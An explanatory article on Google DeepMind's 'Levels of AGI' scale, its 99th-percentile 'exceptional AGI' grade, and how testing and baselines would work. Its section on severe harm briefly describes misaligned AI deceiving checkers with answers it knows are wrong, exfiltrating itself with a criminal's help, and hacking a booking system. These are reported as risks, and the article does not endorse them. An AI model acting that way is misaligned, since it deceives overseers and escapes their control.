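# How Google DeepMind's levels of AGI define AGI for judging risk

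## What the definition is used for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which are tasks that require thinking but not a body. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only one job, however well. AI companies say they aim to build AGI, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some researchers expect the most serious dangers of AI to begin with it. People apply different standards for AGI because this definition doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with or which cognitive tasks to include.

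*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses one of these grades, exceptional AGI, as the capability level for planning DeepMind's safety work. A system at that grade matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Anyone judging a claim about the dangers of AGI in this sense needs to know what the grade means and how far it can be relied on.

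### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a warning about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-copying factories, or military production run entirely by AI, would push evenly matched powers into a sudden arms race and reward whoever struck first. He used the term to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Because he was worried about this danger, he defined AGI by whether it could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

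Computer scientists got the term separately, from the search for a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard of it only some years later. The date is slightly uncertain: *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the term to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" and a 2023 TIME profile of Legg also gives 2002.

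Goertzel and Pennachin's book described AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. This description doesn't compare AI with people or set a percentile. The term was used to rally researchers at the time, which didn't require a threshold. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess and who wanted to return to its original ambition. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI then, took the term as a slight on everyone else's research.

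Definitions that set a threshold for AGI differ on what a system must do to meet it. Morris and colleagues compare nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, the oldest of them Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a person has to tell a machine's written answers from a human's. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most economically valuable work. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Murray Shanahan, in a 2015 book, asked for a system that can *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Gary Marcus also wanted human-like reliability, and one of his proposed tests, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, would require a robot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGIs because they considered generality the key property.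 Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on what a 2023 chatbot could do but disagree on whether it was AGI.

The meaning of AGI has also changed over time. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions stopped covering physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. She also pointed out that some official AI policies refer to AGI, so changing the definition could change how those policies apply. Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists.

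### Three documents from DeepMind

Morris and colleagues wrote the levels paper in 2023, published it at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. They followed the precedent of the numbered levels of driving automation, which had given engineers and policymakers shared terms for self-driving cars. The position paper explains the grades and the reasons for them but does not include a test, because Morris and colleagues thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one group and needed other people's views. The 2025 revision renamed "Virtuoso AGI" to "Exceptional AGI". Scientific American's account of the scale uses the older name for the same grade.

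DeepMind published its safety plan, the paper by Shah and colleagues, in April 2025. It describes how the company plans to build AGI without causing harm serious enough to matter to humanity as a whole, and it covers technical measures more than law or policy. Shah and colleagues call it a roadmap, with many research problems still open. The new name for the 99th-percentile grade comes from this plan, and the levels paper adopted it five months later.

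The third paper, by Burnell and colleagues (16 March 2026), proposes a way to measure general intelligence. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving AI systems and a sample of people the same tasks for each. This would produce a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses, whereas the levels paper gives a single grade. Many of the necessary tests did not yet exist. On 17 March, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public competition to build the tests. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-authored all three papers, so the differences between the papers are unlikely to reflect rival camps inside the company.

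### What a percentile is

Suppose a thousand people run a half-marathon. The runner who comes tenth has beaten 990 of them, or 99%, and so is at the 99th percentile. Someone in the middle of the field is at about the 50th. A percentile gives only a person's rank within a group, so it doesn't show a runner's time or how far behind the next runner was.

A runner's rank also depends on who else is in the race. A middling club runner would place at a high percentile if every adult in town had to run, including those who never exercise, but would come last among Olympic qualifiers. For every grade that they express as a percentile, Morris and colleagues therefore compare the system only with adults who have the skill in question. They would measure a system's written English, for example, only against people who are literate and fluent in English.

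Burnell and colleagues instead propose measuring a system by the share of people it outperforms in a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. Most people in such a sample would have no training in a specialised task such as drafting a contract, so the 99th percentile would be much easier to reach than among lawyers. A claim that a system has reached "the 99th percentile" is therefore incomplete without the comparison group and the tasks.

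### Severe harm, existential risk, misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues define severe harm as harm from an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". An event that permanently destroys humanity clearly counts, while a self-driving car crash does not, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly. They set no exact threshold and leave the cases in between for society to judge, because in their view an AI company has no standing to do so.

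Shah and colleagues treat severe harm separately because developers cannot handle it the way they handle most risks, by releasing a product in stages and fixing what goes wrong. That approach does not work for an accident that humanity must avoid even once. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis before any test.

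Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Such a catastrophe would be an extreme case of severe harm, but humanity could recover from some severe harms. Evidence that a system could cause severe harm therefore doesn't by itself show that it could cause an existential catastrophe.

The safety plan focuses on severe harm from misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might use one to attack a power grid. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. One example from Shah and colleagues is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has the information that they are wrong. "Knowingly" here includes acting on a bias that training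 has made instinctive, or treating a harmful action as good because of training. One incident can involve both misuse and misalignment, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers. Shah and colleagues also describe harm from honest mistakes and harm from the interaction of many actors, but the plan does not cover either kind.

DeepMind's public announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses looser wording. It describes misalignment as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions, and gives the example of a system that hacks a cinema's booking software to get seats that other people have already taken. It also includes the spread of inaccurate information in present-day misuse. Neither example comes near severe harm. A statistic about "misuse" or "misalignment" in the announcement's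 sense may therefore count many incidents unrelated to the dangers the safety plan is meant to address.

### Three jobs for one word

Morris and colleagues open their paper by saying that AGI "maps onto goals for, predictions about, and risks of AI". Setting goals, making predictions and judging risks each require different things from a definition.

AGI can be a useful research goal even when it is vaguely defined, because researchers can work toward it without knowing exactly what would count as reaching it. According to TIME, DeepMind's founders set up the company in 2010 with the mission of developing AGI. A mission like that steers researchers toward systems with broad abilities rather than another system that excels at a single game.

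A forecast needs a threshold that people who disagree would all recognise once a system had reached it. In a 2011 interview Legg gave a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028, and he told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind. Whether he is right will depend partly on what counts as human-level. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. If so, forecasters would do better to predict when a system will pass a particular test or reach a particular grade than when AGI will arrive. Morris and colleagues also consider predictions about AGI's effects, such as the widespread replacement of human labour or a military advantage for the country that has it. These predictions also depend on which abilities the term includes.

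The third use is to mark where extreme danger begins. Morris and colleagues attribute this use to "some" people, who view AGI as the point at which a system might deceive and manipulate, accumulate resources, outwit humans in many domains or improve itself repeatedly. Gubrud used the word in much the same way in 1997, though he saw the danger in what rival states would do with such machines. Marking where danger begins is harder than marking when a goal has been reached, because a mistake in either direction does harm. A threshold set above the abilities that do the damage gives warning too late, while one set far below them leads developers and governments to guard against systems that could not have done much harm, and they may take the next warning less seriously.

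Morris and colleagues at DeepMind write that many concerns about existential risk are most likely to emerge at exceptional AGI and at the grade above it, artificial superintelligence (ASI), where a system outperforms all humans on a wide range of tasks. Shah and colleagues, also at DeepMind, write that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level can mark where they all begin, and that they use exceptional AGI for illustration. The two statements are compatible, because saying where concerns are most likely to emerge does not set a threshold. But they leave open whether the definition can have this third use as a warning line, with a system's place above or below the 99th percentile of skilled adults showing how close severe harm has come.

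## How to read the table of levels

Readers need to know what would place a system at the exceptional AGI grade before they can use it as a warning line. Morris and colleagues based their grades on six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet, which they drew from what each of the nine earlier definitions got right or wrong. The principles explain features of the scale that otherwise look arbitrary, such as allowing a system to reach the top without a body or to count as AGI before anyone has released it.

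### Nine definitions and six principles

Some of the older definitions depend on what happens inside a machine. Turing proposed his test as a practical way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Morris and colleagues object that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that recent language models already pass some versions of it. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a programmed computer that really has a mind and understands things. Scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, so nobody could apply that standard. Gubrud's 1997 definition required a system to rival the brain in complexity and speed, but the design behind modern language models succeeded without learning the way people do.

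Morris and colleagues draw the principle of *capabilities, not processes* from these cases: a definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI in this sense need not think like a person, be conscious or have feelings. They leave room to revisit the point if researchers get better at interpreting models' inner workings.

The principle of *generality and performance* requires a definition of AGI to cover both how many things a system can do and how well it does them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs because they could discuss many topics in many languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that this breadth matters, but reply that tasks such as writing code or doing mathematics don't count until a model is reliably correct at them. Legg and Goertzel's definition leaves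 open which cognitive tasks to use and which people to compare with.

Marcus proposed five tests for AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Failing some of these might rule a system out as an AGI, but passing all five might not be enough to show that it is one. The cooking test also requires a robot, and robots lag behind software. Morris and colleagues therefore chose cognitive and metacognitive tasks rather than physical ones. They accept that physical skills would make a system more general and that a system might need a body to learn some things about the world, but they don't require one for AGI.

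Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. This part of the principle draws partly on Shanahan's definition, which required the ability to learn and is the only one that Morris and colleagues do not criticize. They include learning because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use, so a system that cannot learn new tasks will not stay general for long.

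OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work has the advantage that it can be measured in money. But artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and a system produces economic value only once people put it to work. Laws, ethical objections or public resistance could keep a very capable system out of use. This is the reason for the principle of *potential, not deployment*, under which a system that could replace workers meets the standard whether or not it has replaced any. The principle also means that nobody has to release a possibly dangerous system to find out its level.

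Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a "modern Turing test" for what he called artificial capable intelligence. An AI system would get $100,000 and have several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues find this narrower than OpenAI's standard and worry that rewarding only profit could encourage harmful ways of making money. But they like that the task is long, complicated and set in the real world. This fits their principle of *ecological validity*, that test tasks should resemble things people value outside the laboratory, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. Such tasks are often harder to score automatically than multiple-choice questions and short puzzles.

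The last principle, *a path, not an endpoint*, is the reason for having levels. Morris and colleagues wanted each level to have its own tests, list of risks and advice on how people should work with the AI. A single threshold would give policymakers no guidance on systems below it, including those already in use.

### The table

The rows of the table show performance and the columns show generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples come from Morris and colleagues, with a short description added where the name alone would not help.

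| Level and threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **0: No AI** | Calculator software; compilers, which translate program code for a computer | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| **1: Emerging**: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU, an early program that followed typed commands about toy blocks | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
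| **2: Competent**: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's detector of toxic comments; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about images; IBM's Watson; leading language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding | Competent AGI: not yet achieved |
| **3: Expert**: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: not yet achieved |
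| **4: Exceptional** (until 2025 "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (the board game Go) | Exceptional AGI: not yet achieved |
| **5: Superhuman**: outperforms all humans | AlphaFold (predicting the shapes of proteins); AlphaZero (board games); Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): not yet achieved |

These placements, including every "not yet achieved", date from 2023, so the table cannot show which level a newer model belongs at. Morris and colleagues also call the placements approximate and say that a clear classification would require a standard set of test tasks.

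The table's ratings of existing systems are rough. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, is Expert Narrow AI (Level 3) because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But Level 3 requires a system to match or beat 90% of adults who have the relevant skill. DALL-E 2 should therefore be compared with people who can draw or paint, and the paper doesn't make that comparison. The estimate may still be correct, but the reason given for it only shows that DALL-E 2 meets a lower standard than the table's.

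DALL-E 2 also shows that a system's level can depend on whether it is graded at its best or in ordinary use. It fell short of Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced unreadable lettering. Morris and colleagues add that it may be only Competent in ordinary use, since most users can't write the instructions that get the best pictures from it. They cite as evidence user studies and an online market where skilled users sell their instructions. They want tests to approximate this ordinary performance. That suits someone deciding whether to buy the system, but it could understate the danger from a skilled attacker, who may get much more out of a system than an average user.

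### What a rating means

A rating gives the *minimum* performance a system reaches on *most* tasks. A Competent AGI is at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it may be at Level 3, 4 or 5 on some of them. The rating is not an average, so very high performance on a few tasks can't make up for weak performance on many others.

In an invented test of ten tasks, a system reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on three tasks, the 90th on another three and the 50th on two more. On the last two, it does no better than an unskilled person. It has therefore reached at least the 90th percentile on six tasks and at least the 50th on eight. If "most" means at least eight of the ten tasks, the system is a Competent AGI. The same system would be an Expert AGI if six tasks were enough, and an Emerging AGI if nine were required.

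Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and we still call them generally intelligent. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. Anyone who reports that a system has reached a level therefore has to say how many of the tasks it passed and which ones it failed.

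Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. These models therefore appear twice in the table, as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks and as Emerging AGI across the whole range. The paper recommends that developers publish the mix of levels along with each model.

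A system's mix of abilities can matter more for safety than its overall level. Two systems could both be Competent AGI while one is far stronger at chemical engineering and the other at ethical reasoning. Morris and colleagues warn that a system may be dangerous if it becomes skilled at chemical engineering well before it becomes skilled at ethical reasoning.

The comparison group changes from unskilled people at Level 1 to skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4 and everyone at Level 5. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is therefore larger than it looks. Level 1, called "Emerging", covers everything from a beginner's attempt to work just below that of the median professional. For example, a system that translated Japanese better than 30% of translators would be far more useful than someone who knows no Japanese, but it would still be at Level 1 because it falls short of the 50th percentile.

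The top two levels are also further apart than one percentage point suggests. If a million people have a skill, about 10,000 of them match or outperform a system exactly at the 99th percentile, while none match a Level 5 system. Morris and colleagues also think ASI could do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from huge amounts of data, and communicating with animals. A percentile can't describe these abilities because there are no human scores to rank them against.

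A step from one level to the next does not represent a fixed amount of progress or time. Morris and colleagues expect that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system that becomes good at learning new skills could reach the next level much faster than it reached the last.

### Where other definitions fall

Because the scale has several grades, it can accommodate people who use "AGI" for quite different things. Morris and colleagues place five of the nine definitions on it:

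| Definition | Grade |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: the leading chatbots of 2023 | Level 1, Emerging AGI |
| Legg: the cognitive tasks people typically do | Level 2, Competent AGI |
| Shanahan: learning as broad a range of tasks as a human | Level 2, Competent AGI |
| Suleyman: complex, many-step tasks in the real world | Level 2, Competent AGI |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Level 4, Exceptional AGI |

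"Levels of AGI" says that Competent AGI is the best overall match for what people have meant by "AGI", and that reaching it may set off rapid social change. Exceptional AGI, the level in DeepMind's safety plan, is therefore a much higher standard than AGI in the usual sense. A company could build AGI by Legg's definition and still be two levels short of the system that the plan describes.

The match between OpenAI's charter and Level 4 is less certain than the others. Morris and colleagues treat the charter as a standard of replacing labour and say only that this fits Level 4 better. If "outperform humans" means outperforming a typical worker, a system a little above the 50th percentile would qualify. It would need to reach the 99th percentile only if the phrase means outperforming nearly everyone who does the job. Morris and colleagues also expect job losses from AI to come with Expert AGI,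 one level lower. The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which no level on the scale requires. Quoting the charter is therefore safer than calling its standard "Level 4".

OpenAI has its own numbered scale, which is easy to confuse with DeepMind's. Fortune (2024) described it as having five tiers and noted that one of them, AI that does the work of an organisation, has no counterpart on DeepMind's scale. A news report that an OpenAI model has reached "level 3" is therefore not evidence that the model performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which is DeepMind's threshold for level 3.

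### From "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional"

Level 4 was renamed, but its standard did not change. In their note on the 2025 version, Morris and colleagues mention the new name and a small change to the title, made to meet the conference's rules, but no change to any threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, reproduces the scale with the new name and still sets Level 4 at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

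The discussion of language models' performance still describes the models of September 2023, so the 2025 date does not show that anyone has reassessed the systems in the table.

### Why autonomy has a separate scale

The levels measure how capable a system is. Morris and colleagues treat how much it acts on its own as a separate matter, although people often imagine AGI as a machine that acts independently. Greater capability makes more independence possible, but designers and users decide how much to allow. They could build an AGI and not let it act alone, or give it more freedom in some settings than in others.

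"Levels of AGI" gives the example of self-driving cars. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may want to drive themselves when they are learning, taking a driving test, or driving for pleasure, or when extreme weather has made the sensors unreliable. The car's autonomy would vary from trip to trip even though its abilities stayed the same.

The separate scale has six autonomy levels. For each one, the last column gives the capability at which Morris and colleagues think it is likely to work well enough for people to adopt.

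| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI needed |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and AI handles routine parts | Revising a text with a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
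| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training at chess with a program that plays and analyses games | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads while the person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

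Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to reach the same row. A general system is better at some tasks than others, so an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or even Expert at the job someone wants done. Morris and colleagues made these predictions in 2023 about what people would find workable, and did not test them.

The level names and numbers are easy to misread. "Expert" is Level 3 for performance but Level 4 for autonomy. "Level 5" can mean a superhuman system or a fully autonomous one. In the car industry's numbering, it means a car that can drive itself everywhere, which Morris and colleagues would probably classify as narrow AI at Level 4 or 5. "Agent" here means a fully autonomous system, which is stricter than ordinary use. Lassiter and Bent note that most systems now called AI agents are not fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues also assume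 that an AI at autonomy level 5 behaves as its users intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them. A badly behaved system left to run alone would be independent but would not meet that assumption.

Other researchers separate autonomy from capability even further. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2025 scale by Feng and colleagues that grades autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability, for example by making a very capable system ask for approval at every step. If so, we would learn little from capability tests alone about how much freedom a system has in use.

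Morris and colleagues argue that risk depends on capability and autonomy together, and also on the task, the setting and the user. Exceptional AGI describes only capability, so a claim about what such a system would do to the world also needs an assumption about what people let it do, or about whether it could escape their limits.

### Is "narrow or general" too coarse?

The performance side of the table has six rows, but the generality side has only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting an AI system's effects requires knowing how narrow or general it is. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the objection comes partly from inside the company. They propose five grades, plus a zero for a system that can't do a task in any domain:

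- **G.1, single speciality:** the system masters one task, such as one game, and can't carry the skill over even to close relatives of it.
- **G.2, task domain mastery:** it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3, multiple task domain mastery:** it works successfully in several domains that need different abilities, for example language, logic and creative work.
- **G.4, majority task domain mastery:** it works successfully in most domains of human cognitive work.
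- **G.5, fully general:** it can do every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the grades to four systems. AlphaGo gets G.1 because it only plays Go. Waymo's self-driving car gets G.2 because driving combines several related tasks, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles. The table of levels would label both just "narrow". ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model that can also operate software tools, both get G.3. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in the general column, but its G.3 grade on the finer scale means it doesn't cover most human cognitive work.

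The two-column table is least helpful for systems between narrow and general. A system that reaches the 99th percentile in programming, persuasion and biology but is poor at everything else doesn't cover most cognitive tasks, so it can't be Exceptional AGI. The table classes it as Exceptional Narrow AI, alongside Deep Blue, although its possible effects are very different from those of a chess computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call it G.3. They say the difference in generality matters because a specialised system can do serious harm in its own field, while one that works across many fields can spread problems from one to another.

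In their grades of generality, however, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify how well a system must do a task to "master" it or to work "successfully". They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5 the same grade although they credit Claude with stronger reasoning, and they record the difference under other headings, such as the complexity of the goals that a system can pursue. These finer grades therefore can't replace the percentiles, but someone could use both and describe the imagined system as "99th percentile of skilled adults, G.3".

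The table's five percentile levels measure performance, which is separate from generality. Deep Blue is at Level 4 although it can only play chess, and moving up from Competent AGI to Exceptional AGI means doing the required range of tasks better, not necessarily doing more of them. Even specialists don't always keep performance and generality apart. Lassiter and Bent introduce the levels as gradations of generality, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call Levels 2 to 5 "higher levels of generality" in a footnote.

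## How to test a system against the 99th percentile

Morris and colleagues set a threshold for each level but propose no benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anyone who wants to place a system on the scale has to choose tasks, choose the people to compare the system with, measure those people, score the system, and combine its scores into one level. Different choices can move the same system by more than one level.

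### Choosing the tasks

The tasks must be cognitive, and Morris and colleagues want them to cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills. Some must also test metacognitive abilities, including theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. Another is knowing when to ask for help, which requires a system to predict how well it will do on a task and judge afterwards how well it did.

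Nobody could list everything a general system can do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark with an agreed way of adding tasks. They would treat a system as general for practical purposes if it passed most of the benchmark, including newly added tasks. It might still fail tests nobody has tried, but they think the remaining failures would eventually be too unusual to matter.

Showing that a system falls short looks easier. Morris and colleagues write that testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But a single failure wouldn't be enough if, as they expect, the pass mark is below 100%.

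The mix of tasks also affects the result. A benchmark with forty programming tasks and two negotiation tasks would favour a system that programs well, even if every task were fair. The levels paper gives no rule for balancing different kinds of task.

Psychologists have many tests of human abilities, but Morris and colleagues warn that these may lack construct validity for computers, meaning they may not measure the intended ability. For example, repeating a long string of digits tests a person's memory, but a program can do it by copying the text. Morris and colleagues expect open-ended and interactive tasks to resemble real activities more closely. Some of these need human judges, so a system's percentile would depend partly on who judged it.

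Testers also have to decide whether to include dangerous abilities, such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry. Morris and colleagues lean towards including them because most of these skills also have good uses, and they suggest testing them in a closed-off environment. However, a public test could help malicious developers train systems to be better at them. A system could earn a high level on a benchmark that left these abilities out, so anyone using a level to judge risk should check what the benchmark covered.

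### Choosing the comparison group

Above Level 1, the percentiles in the levels paper refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose, for example, that 2% of adults can program, and all of them outrank everyone who can't. Among 10,000 adults, 200 are programmers. A system at the 99th percentile of all adults outranks 9,900 people: the 9,800 who can't program and 100 of the 200 who can. It is therefore only as good as the median programmer, which is Level 2. To reach Level 4, it would have to outrank 198 of the 200 programmers, which would put it at the 99.98th percentile of all adults.

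The gap grows as the skill gets rarer. If only one adult in 200 could program, a system could be at the 99th percentile of all adults and still be worse than every programmer.

Morris and colleagues don't specify how much skill makes someone "skilled". In their example of written English, the comparison group is everyone who is literate and fluent, most of whom don't write for a living. For programming, the equivalent group might be anyone who can write a working program. Including only professional programmers would set a higher bar, but either group could be described as skilled adults.

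The bar also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. For example, to test whether a self-driving car is safe enough, Morris and colleagues would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. They leave the choice open for other tasks. If the comparison group can use AI tools, its scores should rise as the tools improve, so a system could fall below the 99th percentile without getting any worse.

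### Collecting human baselines

A human baseline is the scores of a sample of people who do the same tasks as the system under the same conditions. The levels paper doesn't say how large the sample should be. A test of the 99th percentile needs a large one, because a sample of 100 skilled adults would include, on average, only one person in the top 1%.

Suppose a tester picks skilled adults at random and wants a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 1%. Each person has a 99% chance of not being in the top 1%, so the chance that nobody in the sample is in the top 1% is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of people. That chance is 37% for 100 people and first falls below 5% at 299, so the tester needs 299 people.

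If a system outscores everyone in a sample of 299 skilled adults, the tester can be 95% confident that it is at or above the 99th percentile on that task. If more than 1% of skilled adults could match or beat the system, a sample of that size would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. If one person in the sample matches or beats the system, the tester needs a sample of 473 people for the same confidence.

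One sample of skilled adults won't be enough for a whole benchmark, because surgeons and translators have different skills. A benchmark of 100 tasks that each need a different skill could require nearly 30,000 people, many of them busy and expensive specialists.

Existing human studies can be too small to show where the 99th percentile lies. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports on a competition built around ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its human study used groups of two to ten people, which was enough for its purpose of showing that people with no prior training can solve every puzzle. But a random group of ten has less than a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 1%.

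### Scoring the system

The system then does the same tasks, and the tester ranks it against the comparison group on each one. This can test for the 99th percentile only if the top 1% do clearly better on the tasks than the very good people just below them. If nearly everyone gets full marks, a system with full marks has matched both the median person and the best.

The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. If a system solves a problem 30% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 97%. A tester who counts the system's best of ten tries may be comparing it with people who had only one. The levels paper has no rule about this. A report should give both the single-try and the best-of-ten result, since the second may be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

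### Combining the scores

The rule for combining scores matters most when a system's abilities are uneven. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, calls this "jagged intelligence", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). One of the company's models won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models still made mistakes in elementary mathematics.

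Consider an imaginary system that takes a benchmark of 100 tasks. It is at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60 tasks, the 90th on 85 and the 50th on 95. On the last five it does about as well as an unskilled person. Its level depends on the share of tasks required:

| Required share of tasks | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 4, Exceptional AGI | It reaches the 99th percentile on 60 tasks |
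| 80% | 3, Expert AGI | 60 tasks are too few for Level 4, but it reaches the 90th percentile on 85 |
| 90% | 2, Competent AGI | 85 tasks are too few for Level 3, but it reaches the 50th percentile on 95 |
| All | 1, Emerging AGI | It is below the 50th percentile on five tasks |

The wording of the levels paper fits more than one row. Morris and colleagues write that a system passing "the majority" of the benchmark at a level can be assumed to be at that level, but they also mention 90% as an example of a rule they hesitate to adopt. The imaginary system's ratings under these two rules are two levels apart.

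A system at the 99th percentile on most tasks would also be unlike a person at the 99th percentile on one. If skills were unrelated and everyone had been trained in all of them, one person in 100 would be in the top 1% at a given skill, one in 10,000 at two, and one in 10 billion at five, and fewer than 10 billion people are alive. Real skills are related, since someone who is good at physics is probably good at mathematics too, so more people would be in the top 1% at several skills. But hardly anyone is in the top 1% at everything, and nobody is a leading surgeon, lawyer, programmer, translator and composer. An Exceptional AGI would therefore exceed any single person overall, though about one specialist in a hundred might still match or beat it on a given task.

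Ranking people by their total score would set a much lower bar than requiring the 99th percentile on most tasks. Someone at the 99th percentile for total score would usually be below the 99th percentile on most of the individual tasks.

### DeepMind's 2026 protocol

Burnell and colleagues make several of the choices the levels paper leaves open. Their protocol tests ten faculties taken from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Two of these, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

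| Faculty | What it covers | Examples of abilities to test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information | Recognising objects, following speech, understanding a text |
| Generation | Producing output | Writing, speaking, operating a computer, moving a body or robot |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Learning by watching others, by practice or from rewards |
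| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Recalling facts and events, remembering to do something later, dropping outdated information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Logical deduction, analogy, finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
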